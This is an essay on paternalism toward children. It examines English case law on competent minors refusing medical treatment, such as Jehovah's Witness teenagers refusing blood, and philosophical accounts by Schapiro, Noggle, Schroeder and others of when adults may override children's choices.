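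The Court of Appeal had preferred a fixed limit of 16 because people need certainty about the law. Lord Scarman replied that judges should not impose fixed limits on growing up "where nature knows only a continuous process", and that Parliament could set a rigid limit if the country wanted one. Earlier judges had given less weight to a child's intelligence. In 1860 Chief Justice Cockburn refused to let a girl's "intellectual precocity" lower the age at which she could leave her father, reasoning that precocity might well lead her into irreparable harm.

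Parliament had already provided in 1969 that a 16- or 17-year-old's consent to treatment is as effective as an adult's. But as Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Capacity Report* (2025) points out, the 2005 Act applies to people of 16 and over only where statute provides that it does. For example, only adults can make a legally binding refusal of treatment in advance.

Within seven years of *Gillick*, the Court of Appeal had decided that competent minors are not as free to refuse treatment as they are to accept it. Someone who had read only *Gillick* would expect them to be free to do both.

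### Re R and Re W

R, a 15-year-old girl with an intermittent psychotic illness, refused antipsychotic drugs when she was lucid. In 1991 the Court of Appeal held that a child whose understanding fluctuated in this way was not Gillick competent, which was enough to decide the case. Lord Donaldson went further and said that even if a competent child refused treatment, a doctor could treat her with her parents' consent. He compared consent to a key that unlocks the door to treatment, with the child and her parents each holding one.

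*Re W* followed in 1992. The Independent's *Court can order medical treatment for minor* (1992) reports the facts, calling the girl J. She was 16 and had lost both parents by the age of eight and her grandfather at 13. She had anorexia and refused to move from a residential unit to a specialist eating disorders hospital. Mr Justice Thorpe, who decided C's case the following year, found that she could make an informed decision but ordered the move anyway. By the time her appeal was heard, she was at risk of irreversible damage to her brain and reproductive organs, and the Court of Appeal upheld the order.

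Lord Donaldson later regretted comparing consent to a key, since keys can lock doors as well as open them. He preferred to call it a flak jacket, which protects the doctor from being sued or prosecuted for assault. The doctor needs consent from only one source, which can be a competent minor, a parent or the court. If the minor refuses, a parent or the court can still consent.

Lord Justice Balcombe thought judges should begin with a "strong predilection to give effect to the child's wishes" but override them when refusing treatment would probably lead to death or severe permanent injury. Lord Justice Nolan said adults may do what they like with their lives, but courts have a duty to ensure, as far as they can, that children survive to adulthood.

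The Independent reported at the time that, on the judges' reasoning, parents could in theory authorise an abortion for a daughter who did not want one. Lord Donaldson admitted that the scenario was "hair-raising" but trusted medical ethics to prevent it.

*Re W* is poor evidence that the law overrules competent children, because Lord Donaldson himself doubted that anorexia leaves a patient able to choose. Judges can also avoid deciding whether to overrule a competent child by setting a standard of competence that few adults would meet, as Mr Justice Ward did in 1990 in the case of a 15-year-old Jehovah's Witness with leukaemia. Jehovah's Witnesses believe that the Bible forbids them to accept blood. According to Goold's lecture (2021) on children who refuse treatment, conventional drugs offered an 80–90% chance of full remission but would require transfusions, while an alternative offered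 a 60% chance. Ward found the boy intelligent but held that he did not grasp what dying of the disease would be like, and authorised the blood. When the boy turned 18 he refused further transfusions, and he died.

### Two teenagers who refused blood

The Court of Appeal addressed the question directly in *E and F* in December 2021. The patients were Jehovah's Witnesses aged 16 years 8 months and 17 years 5 months (Granet, 2021, *Jehovah's Witnesses and blood transfusions for 16- and 17-year-olds*). Nobody disputed that they understood what they were refusing.

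E had appendicitis. She consented in writing to the operation but refused blood in any circumstances. According to *The Inherent Jurisdiction and Serious Medical Treatment* (Patel, Gardner and Kelly, 2022), the risk of a haemorrhage requiring a transfusion was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, but such a bleed would probably develop very fast. The hospital applied to the High Court the day after the diagnosis. E opposed the application without a lawyer, with her father beside her. Mrs Justice Theis ruled that the doctors could give E blood if she lost a lot of blood, and surgery began about an hour later.

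F had torn his spleen when he came off his motorbike. If a clot loosened, he could bleed again a week or more later. The doctors put that risk at about 10% and falling daily. The bleed might be minor, or it might be catastrophic and require surgery within 30 to 60 minutes. The hospital asked for an order lasting 100 days, then reduced its request to 21 days. Mrs Justice Judd heard from F and his parents, gave F's views very great weight, and made the order.

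Neither teenager needed blood in the end, but both appealed. They argued that judges should presume in favour of a competent young person's decision unless it would probably lead to serious harm or death. They would surely have won on that test, since serious harm was unlikely in both cases.

The Court of Appeal dismissed both appeals, for reasons set out in 39 Essex Chambers' *E & F (Minors)* (2021). A judge first establishes the facts, including the risk, then decides whether it is necessary to act now, and finally assesses the young person's welfare. "Risk" can mean how likely an event is or how bad it would be, so a risk of death can be serious even when death is very unlikely. The welfare assessment balances two "transcendent factors", the preservation of life and personal autonomy, with no presumption in favour of the minor's decision. The court can overrule the decision of anyone under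 18, and the judges left it to Parliament to change that.

The teenagers' lawyers had also argued that the orders were unnecessary because doctors could give blood in an emergency without asking anyone. The judges doubted this, because the emergency power is for patients who can't express a view, and these two had foreseen the situation and refused. Their reasoning shows surprisingly strong respect for a refusal that they were allowing other people to override.

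### What the judges relied on instead of incompetence

The rule is clearest in E's two decisions about the same operation. Her consent to surgery was sufficient by itself, but her refusal of blood was only something for the judge to consider. The judge didn't find that E understood appendectomies but not transfusions, so incompetence can't explain the difference.

The judges accepted that E and F were both competent to refuse treatment and overruled them anyway, so setting a higher standard of competence for refusing than for consenting would not explain their decisions. The philosopher John Harris called it "palpable nonsense" to suppose that someone might be competent to consent to a treatment but not to refuse it. That is a bit strong, because a frightened patient may understand enough to follow her doctor's advice but not enough to reject it sensibly.

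Welfare, the reason the judges gave, can't be the whole explanation either, because C had at least as much at stake as E did and a judge protected his right to refuse. In English law, welfare justifies overruling a competent person only if she is under 18. The judges took that age condition from earlier law, and a philosophical justification would have to explain it.

Courts occasionally let competent minors refuse treatment. In *Re J (Blood Transfusion)* (2024), an electrical apprentice aged 17 years 7 months needed keyhole surgery on a blocked kidney and refused blood on religious grounds. The surgeon had done more than 190 similar operations and could not recall having to transfuse a patient. Mr Justice Cobb wrote that respect for a mature child's views must not be a "tokenistic mantra". He called the decision "extremely finely balanced" and let the refusal stand, and the operation went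 well.

J may not have been in less danger than E, since a surgeon could easily do 190 operations without seeing a 1 in 1,000 risk occur. But J was nearly a year older, and he had a lawyer and time to prepare. He gave evidence straight after the surgeons and had supported a dying friend. Cobb also noted that no court could have interfered if the operation had been six months later.

Even so, J won on different grounds from those an adult would rely on. Cobb concluded that letting J's own decision prevail was in his best interests, partly because J would feel "tormented" by having other people's blood in his veins. This treated J's autonomy as one part of his welfare, so a boy with the same beliefs who would probably get over a transfusion would have had a weaker case. An adult doesn't have to show that being overruled would distress him.

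### For and against the rule

In *Transitional Paternalism* (2015), the philosopher Neil Manson defended the rule without claiming that teenagers are less competent to refuse treatment than to consent to it. He compared the rule to a joint bank account from which either holder may authorise a payment but neither may block one. When people share a power in this way, one person's consent is enough even if another refuses, however competent each of them is. On this view, adolescents should gain powers over their own treatment before others entirely lose theirs.

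Lawlor (2016), in *Ambiguities and Asymmetries in Consent and Refusal*, objected that adolescents are offered a sham choice if a court can authorise treatment they refuse. If Mrs Jones tells her daughter Lisa that paying the rent is up to her, but intends to pay it from their joint account if Lisa doesn't, then Lisa has no choice at all. Manson answered in *When is a choice not a choice?* that the choice is genuine if the bank asks Lisa first and tells her that it will ask her mother if she declines. Similarly, the court becomes involved only after the adolescent has refused, and it may decide not to authorise the treatment.

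This answers the charge of deception well, so long as doctors are frank about what will happen after a refusal. But it shows only that the arrangement is coherent, as Manson acknowledged. Someone could design a similar joint arrangement for adults' medical treatment, but hardly anyone would want it.

Skelton, Forsberg and Black, in *Overriding Adolescent Refusals of Treatment* (2021), probably give the best defence of overriding these refusals, because they try to explain how adolescents differ from adults. They think that what is good for an adult depends mainly on what she values, whereas some things are good for an adolescent whether she values them or not. One of these is "shielding", or not having to bear full responsibility for her choices. A 16-year-old gets useful practice in making decisions whether she consents to treatment or refuses it. But consenting carries little risk, whereas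 if she refuses she may die, and she may be acting on values that she will later abandon. It is therefore good for her that someone can overrule her refusal.

Shielding makes most sense for a teenager who is torn, such as a girl who wants to live but can't face accepting blood in front of her family and congregation. She can refuse it and let a judge decide for her. Shielding makes less sense for E and F, who still resented the orders after recovering, or for J, who asked the court not to shield him. Skelton and colleagues can reply that shielding is good for J even though he doesn't want it, but then they need to explain why it stops being good for him, or stops justifying force, when he turns eighteen.

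The strongest objection to the rule is that it makes a competent minor's judgment decisive mainly when she agrees with her doctors. Doctors generally offer treatments they recommend, so consenting usually means following their advice. Her competence matters most when she disagrees, but then a judge can overrule her. University Hospital Southampton's *Jehovah's Witnesses a change of direction for surgical children* counts four reported English cases up to 2023 in which a hospital went to court because a capable child had refused blood around the time of surgery. The judges overruled three of them. The fourth, DV, was in palliative care, and his hospital supported his refusal.

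A defender can fairly say that reported cases give a skewed picture, because hospitals go to court only when a life may be at stake, not to force a 16-year-old to have her wisdom teeth out. But the objection still holds for the most serious decisions, where the law most firmly protects an adult's right to choose.

The law does not treat capacity as decisive in every case for adults either. In 2026, 39 Essex Chambers reports, seven Supreme Court judges held that a person who lacks capacity to decide about her residence and care can still consent to arrangements that would otherwise deprive her of liberty. Her agreement can therefore have legal force, even though a competent 17-year-old's refusal may have none.

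### Sixteen for some things and eighteen for others

Legislatures mostly set fixed ages, and lately they have raised some and lowered others. Australia has raised the age for social media. Since 10 December 2025, platforms such as Instagram and TikTok have had to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from having accounts. Most had previously admitted users at 13. Companies can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. A parent can't give permission, and a 14-year-old can't get an exemption by showing that she understands the risks.

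In July 2025 the British government announced that it would lower the voting age for general elections from 18 to 16, and in February 2026 it introduced a bill to do so. Scotland and Wales had already made the same change for elections to their own parliaments.

The "maturity gap" that Icenogle and colleagues found between reasoning and self-restraint makes these policies easier to reconcile. Voters have weeks to think, whereas someone scrolling through videos at midnight mostly needs the self-control to stop. On that evidence, 16 is a reasonable age for voting and, if anything, early for social media. The medical rule fits the evidence less well. J had months to think about blood transfusions and discussed them at length with his surgeons, so his refusal was the kind of decision that 16-year-olds make about as well as adults do.

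But voting ages are weak evidence about paternalism, because keeping 15-year-olds from voting mainly protects everyone else from their choices. Voting ages aren't part of a general test of competence either, since no adult in Britain loses the vote for lack of mental capacity. Australia's age limit is a better comparison because it is meant to protect the children it restricts. Like the English rule on refusing treatment, it applies to competent and incompetent children alike.

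If the British change takes effect as planned, a 16-year-old in E's position will be able to vote in parliamentary elections but still won't be able to count on a hospital respecting her refusal of blood. The Court of Appeal left any reform of that rule to Parliament.

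## The lack of a settled will: judging whether a choice is the person's own

The judges who let doctors give E blood accepted that she understood what she was refusing. Someone defending their decision could say that understanding wasn't enough. Perhaps at 16 she hadn't yet worked out her own views, and the refusal came more from her upbringing than from her. On this view, she lacked a settled will, meaning a stable standpoint of her own from which she endorsed or rejected her desires, so that her choices counted as hers.

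Schapiro gives the most influential defense of this ground in *What is a child?* (1999). She describes treating someone like a child as treating her as if her life were "not quite her own to lead", and asks what a child must be for that to be appropriate. Schapiro returned to the question in a 2003 paper and changed part of her answer.

### Choosing badly and not yet choosing

Philosophers since Plato have justified adult authority by saying that children lack reason. Schapiro points out that this can mean two things. It can mean that children make bad choices, which is the appeal to incompetence, or what she calls the proficiency argument. Or it can mean that children can't yet make choices of their own, good or bad. She calls this the attributability argument, because on this view we can't attribute a child's choices to her in the way we attribute an adult's choices to him. Most writers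 rely on the proficiency argument, often without separating the two, but Schapiro thinks only the attributability argument works.

Schapiro judges an argument by whether it could satisfy Howard Cohen, whom she calls a "deep liberal". Cohen wanted to give children advisers they were free to ignore. He would say that if we respect people only while we approve of their choices, we don't respect them as persons at all.

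Schapiro states Cohen's principle in terms borrowed from Immanuel Kant, who held that we must never treat the humanity in anyone merely as a means. By humanity Kant meant the power of choice. On a weak reading, this lets us interfere with someone's choices whenever doing so protects her interests, which permits a great deal of paternalism. A stronger reading lets us interfere only to develop her power of choice, but that would still allow one adult to take charge of improving another's judgment, as if she were his pupil. Schapiro ascribes to Cohen the strictest reading, on which force, coercion and deception are wrong whatever good they do, because they deprive the other person of the chance to accept or refuse.

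Evidence that children choose badly makes no difference to a principle this strict. Most people are less consistent than Cohen. They think an adult may decide for himself whether or not it does him any good, but that a child may decide only if it does. Schapiro doubts that both views can be held consistently unless some deeper difference separates children from adults. She credits the question to Francis Schrag, who explained in *The Child in the Moral Order* how philosophers came to need such a difference. Plato and Aristotle assumed that men differ greatly in ability and that society should rank them accordingly. Modern philosophers stopped ranking adults but still ranked them above children, and Schrag complained that they hardly examined this distinction even though so much now depended on it.

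Cohen's principle forbids us to override a person's power of choice, so it doesn't apply where no such power exists. An infant needs warmth but has no opinion about how to get it, so offering her a blanket is not really different from imposing one. By the age of two, though, she can make it clear that she wants sandals and not gym shoes. To satisfy Cohen's principle, Schapiro has to show that this isn't yet the kind of choice it protects.

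### The friend who quits her job

Schapiro starts with an adult, a woman prone to episodes of severe depression in which her work gives her no pleasure and she feels a strong pull toward harming herself. During one episode she decides to quit a job she normally finds satisfying. A friend may certainly try to talk her out of it. If that fails, may he get her into his car by pretending he will drive her to work, and take her somewhere that usually makes her feel better, hoping she will forget the plan?

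Schapiro thinks that even a strict opponent of paternalism could allow something like this. The reason has to be that depression has taken over the faculties with which the woman makes up her mind, so the plan to quit is not her own. Her friend can then interfere with the plan without overriding the woman's own choice. Her mistake in quitting can't be the reason, because healthy people also quit good jobs by mistake, and their friends may not trick them into cars to stop them.

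Schapiro suggests that if a depressed person is no longer herself, a child may be not yet herself. She notes that depression is a disease and childhood a normal stage of life. For anyone deciding what to do, it matters more that the woman had a settled will before she fell ill, and that her friend knows roughly what it was: she liked the job. As Grill observes, a child has no such unimpaired state to consult, because she is usually as capable now as she has ever been. Even if her choices aren't fully her own, her father can't tell from that what her own choices would be.

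### Causing an action and authoring it

Schapiro compares actions with property to explain how a child's choices can fail to be hers even though nobody else is making them. A bicycle still belongs to its owner when she is in another city and a thief has it. Her ownership is a matter of what other people are allowed to do with the bicycle without asking her.

An action can likewise belong to someone in two ways. A person produces an action if it results from her beliefs, desires and intentions. She authors it if she stands behind it, so that others must take it to represent her and may hold her responsible for it. A company official who takes responsibility for an employee's bad decision authors something she didn't produce. Schapiro argues that children produce actions they don't yet author.

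Schapiro draws the explanation from Kant. Other animals act on instinct and can't question it. Human beings can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it, and once they do, they need principles of their own to decide by, which take years to form. Infants hardly question their impulses at all. Schapiro likens them to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called "wantons", creatures that have desires but no view about which to act on. Toddlers begin to ask for reasons, and from then on they are partly free of instinct. An adult is someone who has finished forming her own principles. Overruling an adult therefore usurps her authority to decide for herself, an authority a child hasn't yet established.

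This idea helps explain how parents blame their children. Suppose the father from the pajamas case finds that his six-year-old has drawn on his desk with a marker. She knew better and could have stopped herself, so she has none of the usual excuses, and he rightly makes her apologize and clean it up. But he will probably be disappointed in her, whereas he would resent his wife for doing the same thing. Schapiro says that when the father disciplines his daughter, he connects her with the act to show her that this is not the person she should become. If she isn't fully responsible for drawing on the desk, it is at least consistent to think that she doesn't have full authority over her bedtime.

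The example shows that people treat children's actions as only partly their own. Whether they are right to do so depends on whether growing up changes a person in the way Schapiro describes.

### A predicament to be brought to an end

In her 1999 article, which the educational organization PLATO has summarized, Schapiro calls childhood a predicament. She compares the child to people in what Kant called a state of nature. They need rules about property and justice but have no common authority to base them on, so they have to unite into a state. A child likewise needs principles to settle conflicts among her impulses but has no established will to base them on. She becomes an adult by pulling herself together into a single agent who can speak in her own voice. This takes a basic "plan of life", which Schapiro calls character, rather than a principle for every occasion. Children work toward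 it partly by trying on different selves in play.

Schapiro regards childhood as a predicament, and holds that people in a predicament ought to get out of it. Cormier and Rossi (2022), in *Being a Child*, describe the duties that follow. On this view, children have a duty to work their way out of childhood. Adults must help them through discipline and education, and must not hold back their development or treat them as a permanent underclass. Using this authority to keep a child dependent would undermine the reason for having it.

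If adults leave alone a child who can't govern herself, her instincts rule her. But adult rule is just as alien to her, so it needs a justification. Schapiro argued in 2003 that adult rule is no better in itself, and that adults have to make it better. They must protect the child's interests, though well-designed instincts might have done that equally well. They must also lead her toward governing herself, which instinct could never do, so even a kind parent falls short if he keeps her babyish. And as far as possible, they must give her reasons that she could one day adopt as principles of her own, even if she can't follow them yet. A father meets this last condition if he explains that pajamas should suit the weather, but not if he says only that he is in charge.

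Schapiro's two papers differ about older children. In 1999 she held that a child gains authority in one "domain of discretion" after another, so a girl might have the final say about her friendships years before she had it about her medical treatment. Schapiro withdrew this view in a footnote in 2003. She now treats whether adults have authority over children as a single background question, which the attributability argument settles. Adults with that authority then decide how much to allow a child by asking how well the child would manage.

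The change helps Schapiro answer an obvious objection. When parents consider lending their son the car, they ask whether he is likely to crash it, not whether the crash would really be his own act. Schapiro replies that the parents can ask about his driving only because they are already entitled to grant or refuse him the car. Men once had the power to decide what women were allowed to do, but they were never entitled to decide it.

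But the change also makes it harder to say how adults' authority ends. If children gain control over domains one by one, adult authority shrinks as they grow. On the later view, even a 17-year-old with a great deal of freedom has it only at adults' discretion until she becomes a full person. Schapiro's later paper offers no test for recognizing when that has happened.

### A future self who is a stranger

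Noggle's *Special Agents* gives a more down-to-earth account of what children lack. Schapiro counts him as an ally, though his criterion is psychological rather than based on authority, as hers is. Noggle argues that most adults have "core concerns", the deep values and projects that give their lives a direction. These change slowly, and usually for reasons the person could explain. A young child's concerns come and go, and nobody can tell which will still matter to her at 30. An adult can also remember desperately wanting something and then ceasing to want it, which teaches her to keep her options open and to save for needs she doesn't have yet. A child has not lived through enough such changes to expect more of them.

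Noggle describes the adult as extended in time, and he thinks the institutions of a liberal society depend on this. Someone who buys a car still owns it next year and still owes the money on her credit card. A child absorbed in the present can't yet take part on these terms, so a parent makes up for what she lacks. The parent backs the promises she makes to other people and exercises what Noggle calls "prudence by proxy". When she is small, the parent makes the decisions. Later he should let her make them and veto only the disastrous ones.

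Many adults also neglect their future, so Noggle has to explain why this justifies paternalism only over children. He says an imprudent adult chooses to treat her future self as a stranger, when she could identify with the old woman she will become. A child's future self really is a stranger to her, because she cannot identify with the person she will become.

This argument separates a 15-year-old who reasons well from a 40-year-old who reasons no better, but less cleanly than Noggle needs. Grill points out that many people of 25 can't comprehend what they will value at 60 or 80. Godwin cites the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that nobody can know what it is like to be a parent before becoming one, and that parenthood often changes what a person cares about. Noggle could reply that a new mother keeps most of her other concerns and has been through large changes before. That's a fair reply,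 but it makes the difference between the teenager and the adult one of degree. Noggle's argument also seems to apply fully to some adults. Grill describes a man who drifts from one interest to the next, perhaps because of a medical condition. He didn't choose to be like that, and most people would still let him run his own life.

Noggle is more persuasive about where a settled will comes from. Nobody can choose all of her values, because she needs some values to choose by. Parents may therefore pass on their own as a starting point, so long as these are decent and the child remains able to keep, change or discard them. If that is right, a teenager's religion can be her own even if she got it from her parents. Anyone who wants to discount E's refusal of blood has to show that she had never been in a position to question her faith, not just that she acquired it young.

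Franklin-Hall suggests that an established self could also matter because restraint demeans only someone who already has a conception of herself. A toddler isn't insulted when her mother zips up her coat, but a grown man would be if his mother did the same to him. Grill reports a similar argument from Roza Terlazzo, who thinks that interference damages children's self-respect less because settled life projects are less central to who they are.

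This seems true of toddlers, but it soon stops being true as children grow. Schroeder (2020), in *Treating like a child*, mentions that his four-year-old already dislikes being treated like a child, especially by his sister. Godwin adds that adults tend to find a child's embarrassment funny, or to take it as further proof of immaturity, though they would take the same embarrassment seriously in another adult. A ten-year-old whose father walks her into school by the hand may feel demeaned. She has a conception of herself, even if she will have a different one at 20.

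### Too high for adults or too low for children

Anyone who appeals to a settled will has to say how settled it must be. Godwin argues that no answer will separate children from adults. If adults must be free from instinct, no one qualifies as an adult. People choose jobs and marry because it feels right, and psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman have found that quick, automatic judgment is a normal part of adult thinking. If people only need to put their impulses into some sort of order, all but the youngest children qualify. Standards in between are usually too vague for anyone to tell who meets them.

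Amy Mullin argues in *Children, Paternalism and the Development of Autonomy* (2013) that children under ten have some autonomy in some areas of their lives. According to Grill, she looks for four things: goals that are stable enough, the self-control to stick to them, an understanding of how one's actions help or hinder them, and confidence that one can reach them. A nine-year-old who saves her pocket money for six months to buy a bicycle shows all four. The PLATO summary, written by someone who does philosophy with children, also reports that many of them are clear and consistent about the principles they use to choose among their desires.

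Mullin claims only that children have some autonomy in some areas. A girl who can save for a bicycle may have no idea what she wants from her life as a whole, and Schapiro could say that this is what she means by lacking a plan of life. But Schapiro's argument would then require most adults to have such a plan.

Grill doubts that adults have a settled will. Research on decision-making suggests that adults' preferences depend heavily on the context in which they choose, and often conflict from one occasion to another. Grill suspects that adults who think they have what Schapiro calls a "unified regulative perspective" may be deluding themselves. Godwin adds a Pew Research Center survey in which about half of Americans had changed their religion, more of them as adults than as minors. The survey shows that even a very deep commitment can be less settled in an adult than the argument requires,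 though it doesn't show that adults' wills are weak, since people change their minds about religion for good reasons as well as bad ones.

Conly concludes from this kind of research that we have less reason to respect adults' choices than we thought. Grill suggests instead that the will we have reason to respect is less steady and considered than we assumed. If adults' choices deserve respect despite being impulsive and inconsistent, it is hard to dismiss children's choices for the same faults.

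Raising the standard doesn't help Schapiro. Cormier and Rossi discuss Daniel Weinstock's proposal that a person is responsible for her actions only if she follows stable principles, endorses them on reflection, and can reason with them. This is a more convincing picture of a responsible adult, but fewer adults fit it.

Cormier and Rossi also test the idea that children become adults one domain at a time. They consider Laura Dekker, who had to convince a court that she was competent to make her own choices before she could sail around the world. On this idea, she was perhaps an adult about sailing and still a child about her health. Skill at sailing is specific to sailing, but the ability to make one's own decisions seems fairly general. If Dekker had that ability at sea, it is unclear why she would lose it in a hospital. Cormier and Rossi find it more natural to say that she was a child whom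 adults had no right to treat paternalistically, at least in some matters.

Adolescents are the hardest group for Schapiro to place. In 1999 she described them as people "in search of themselves", who identify intensely but provisionally with friends, celebrities and political movements. Schroeder observes that the same is true of many people in their twenties, and of executives in their forties who are having a midlife crisis. If searching for oneself means that one's choices aren't yet one's own, the executive's family would be entitled to stop him from selling the house and buying a boat, but few people think a family has that right unless they also own the house.

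### Adulthood as a status

Schapiro replies to all these comparisons that adulthood is a status, not a degree of skill. According to Schroeder, Schapiro compares it to mastery of a craft. Masters usually have more skill than their apprentices, but skill isn't what makes them masters, so a clumsy master is still a master. The fact that some adults are more impulsive than some children is therefore no objection to her view.

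Godwin notes that Schapiro thinks nobody, adults included, achieves full autonomy in Kant's sense, and that we have to apply the ideal to imperfect people. Cormier and Rossi add that "child" is mainly a moral category for Schapiro, so some arbitrary line-drawing is to be expected. They accept that this may be adequate for purely moral purposes, but they want to explain what a child is. They object that an account that puts people in the wrong group can't help anyone notice when adults treat a child paternalistically without good reason.

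The comparison with masters helps Schapiro less than it seems to. Schroeder says a master differs from an apprentice only in no longer having a master, which is a fact about his relation to someone else and not about his own condition. A guild can also simply decide to confer the title, as the law confers adulthood on everyone at 18. If adulthood is a status of that kind, Godwin's physician can truthfully tell the 12-year-old with the infected foot that she doesn't have it. But she will want to know why the law gives it to a rash man of 42 and not to her. The physician can't cite the man's better judgment, because Schapiro has ruled that out as a basis for the status. If he says the man has made himself into a unified agent, he is again appealing to a fact about the person rather than a conferred status, and a thoughtful 12-year-old may fit that description better than the man does.

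A gradual process can still lead to a sudden difference. Schroeder's example is the sole of a sneaker, which wears down slowly until a sock pokes through. If a will formed this way, Schapiro could admit that children develop by degrees and still claim that adults are different in kind. But she would have to say what change makes the difference and how to detect it. Without some independent sign, those who already have authority could deny full personhood to anyone they wished to keep under it. Schapiro is certain, correctly, that men never had rightful authority over women, but many of the men who claimed it also said that women were not fully rational agents.

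### The bond between parent and child

Schroeder agrees with Schapiro that paternalism is wrong when it interferes with autonomy, and that to act autonomously is to be the author of what one does. But he disagrees that the child's nature is what justifies paternalism toward her. He takes "paternalism" literally, as treating someone as if one were her parent. When paternalism is wrong, he thinks it is wrong because one is not her parent.

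Schroeder begins by asking who may interfere with a child's choices, a question Schapiro sets aside. If a two-year-old has no will of her own, it should make no difference who overrules her, and a stranger at the bus stop would wrong her no more than her father does. So Schapiro needs a further rule to exclude the stranger. She could say that parents hold the authority and delegate it to others, which would explain why a swimming coach may use rewards to get a child through a workout. But a grandmother may offer incentives that the parents don't want her to offer, and a trusted coach may come to guide a child in matters unrelated to swimming. Schroeder thinks their authority comes from their own relationships with the child, and is narrower than a parent's because those relationships are narrower.

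Schroeder also doesn't think that children lack a voice. His own two regularly fight over the same toy in a house with thousands of them. His son can choose a toy for himself, but when his sister is holding one, he chooses that one out of jealousy. Schroeder's test is whether the boy is choosing autonomously this time. If he isn't, his father can steer him toward another toy without overriding a choice that is really his.

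The father is entitled to steer the child because the two have what Schroeder calls a committed, forward-looking relationship of influence. Parents influence their children because they share so much of their lives with them. The relationship is forward-looking because both sides expect it to last for years, and committed because the parent has undertaken to maintain it. People in such a relationship help to make each other who they are. Because a parent is helping to form a self that the child doesn't have yet, he can act on behalf of that self now.

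Schroeder gives the example of a book that his seven-year-old daughter asked him to help her write. He agreed at once. Left alone, she would probably have forgotten about it, as she forgets most of her passing fancies, but he kept them both working on it. He let her stay up late to work on the book, counted it as schoolwork and put some pressure on her to find the time. He thinks that for a few weeks she would have dropped it without his encouragement. Later she pressed him to get back to work, because the fancy had become an ambition of her own.

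He compares this with Bernard Williams's observation about giving reasons. We sometimes tell a person that she has a reason to do something although nothing in her present motives supports it, hoping that saying so will make her care. If it does, what we said becomes true. A single act of parental pressure can't make a parent's guess about what the child really wants come true, but many such acts over several years can.

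The guess may also be wrong, so Schroeder describes the parent as placing a bet. Earl Woods introduced his son Tiger to golf before the boy was two and, by Schroeder's account, coerced him to keep practicing on days when he would rather have stopped. If this shaped Tiger into someone for whom that practice was truly his own, then his father won the bet and did not violate his autonomy. One sign would be that Tiger takes pride in having put in the work, since people don't take that kind of pride in things that were merely done to them. Schroeder says he doesn't know whether Earl Woods won. Many other golf fathers may have done the same and lost, and their sons have a complaint that Tiger perhaps lacks.

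The bet fits much of what parents do, such as insisting on piano lessons. But it leaves a child's position at the time uncertain, because whether her father is overriding her will today depends on who she is in 20 years. He also partly shapes the person who settles the bet, so a father who raised his daughter to want only what he wanted would always win. Schroeder allows for some of this. He thinks parents can wrong a child by taking reckless risks with her autonomy even if they win, and that it is objectionable to groom children to be happy with a low place in an unjust society. These objections don't rest on interference with autonomy, so they need a separate account of what is good for a child or what others owe her.

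The bet also fits protection less well than ambition. Imagine a six-year-old with a terminal illness who refuses her pain medicine because it tastes horrible. Her parents may make her take it, although they have almost no time left to shape her. Schroeder could say that disgust is making the choice for her, as jealousy did for his son. But then the justification comes from the condition of her will, as Schapiro said, and from the good the medicine does. The bond explains why the decision belongs to her parents and not to a passer-by.

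Schroeder accepts that his view permits some paternalism between adults. Spouses, siblings and very close friends can also have committed, forward-looking relationships of influence, so a wife may sometimes push her husband toward becoming someone he will be glad to be. This doesn't alarm Schroeder, because she may do so only in matters where she can expect to influence him. The permission also doesn't extend to governments, as long as the state doesn't, or shouldn't, have this kind of relationship with each citizen. But the husband in the pajamas case is committed to his wife and expects to spend his life with her, and she still has good reason to object when he tries to force her into a different pair.

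Schroeder would probably answer that the husband has little chance of changing what his wife wears to bed. But if that is why he must leave her alone, a wife who is easier to persuade would have less protection than a stubborn one. Schroeder likewise says that parents' authority over teenagers declines because their influence does, so a defiant 15-year-old would escape that authority sooner than an equally sensible sister who still listens to her father.

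## Interest protection: weighing a person's welfare against her liberty

Interest protection is the view that a child's welfare, present and future, justifies overruling her. Most parents would probably give this reason. The dying six-year-old who refuses her pain medicine, for example, would hurt less if she took it. The Court of Appeal gave much the same reason for letting doctors transfuse E. But adults have interests too, and a dying woman of 60 is allowed to refuse the same medicine just because she dislikes the taste. Anyone who defends interest protection has to explain why welfare justifies overruling the girl but not the woman.

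### Rights to care and rights to decide

Perhaps children and adults have different kinds of rights. On the choice theory of rights, also called the will theory, having a right means controlling someone else's duty. For example, a patient with a right to treatment can insist on it or release the doctor from providing it. On the interest theory, a person has a right when some part of her well-being matters enough to put other people under a duty, whether or not she can release them from it.

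An infant can't release anyone from a duty, so on the choice theory she has no rights. Neil MacCormick thought that children plainly do have rights, and concluded that the theory was false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a convinced choice theorist can instead conclude that children have none. This conclusion is less harsh than it sounds, because adults could still have a duty to feed and shelter the infant. Hillel Steiner asks whether it matters if the corresponding rights belong to her or to adults who will do their best for her.

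The choice matters more for older children, who can say no and mean it. Anca Gheaus, in *Children's human rights*, observes that we don't think a ten-year-old can release adults from their duty to give her food or medical care. Children, unlike adults, also have a claim to have somebody take charge of them. If a child has to fend for herself on the streets, most of us think that someone has violated her rights. The interest theory explains both differences rather well, since it would be bad for a ten-year-old to be able to release adults from that duty or to have nobody in charge of her.

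In *Children's Choices or Children's Interests*, Samantha Brennan (2002) proposes a gradualist model of rights. A young child's rights protect her interests, but as she becomes autonomous they come to protect her choices, including choices that are bad for her. For example, her right to medical care might at first be a right to receive treatment and later become a right to refuse it.

This gradual picture of growing up is attractive, but some decisions, such as whether to amputate a foot, can't be made by degrees. When a 15-year-old refuses an operation she needs, someone has to decide whether her right protects her interests or her choice in this case. Brennan ties the shift from protecting interests to protecting choices to the development of autonomy, so we would have to know how autonomous the girl is, and that brings back the earlier disputes about competence and the will.

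### Consulting a child without obeying her

Harry Brighouse, in *How Should Children Be Heard?* (2003), defends the firmer view that children should have only a consultative voice where their fundamental interests are at stake. Adults should take a consultative voice into account, whereas an authoritative voice settles what the person's interests are taken to be. Someone who buys a bottle of water has an authoritative voice, because the shopkeeper has no business asking him to reconsider. A voter on the losing side of a referendum had one too, even though he didn't get his way, because nobody else was entitled to decide what his vote should be. In Brighouse's view, adults should find out what a child wants and then work out whether it would be good for her.

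Unlike the shopper, the adult may not use her authority as she pleases. Brighouse compares it to a judge's authority in a courtroom, which she must use for the sake of a fair trial. On this view, a parent who just does what the child asks is avoiding the hard part of parenting.

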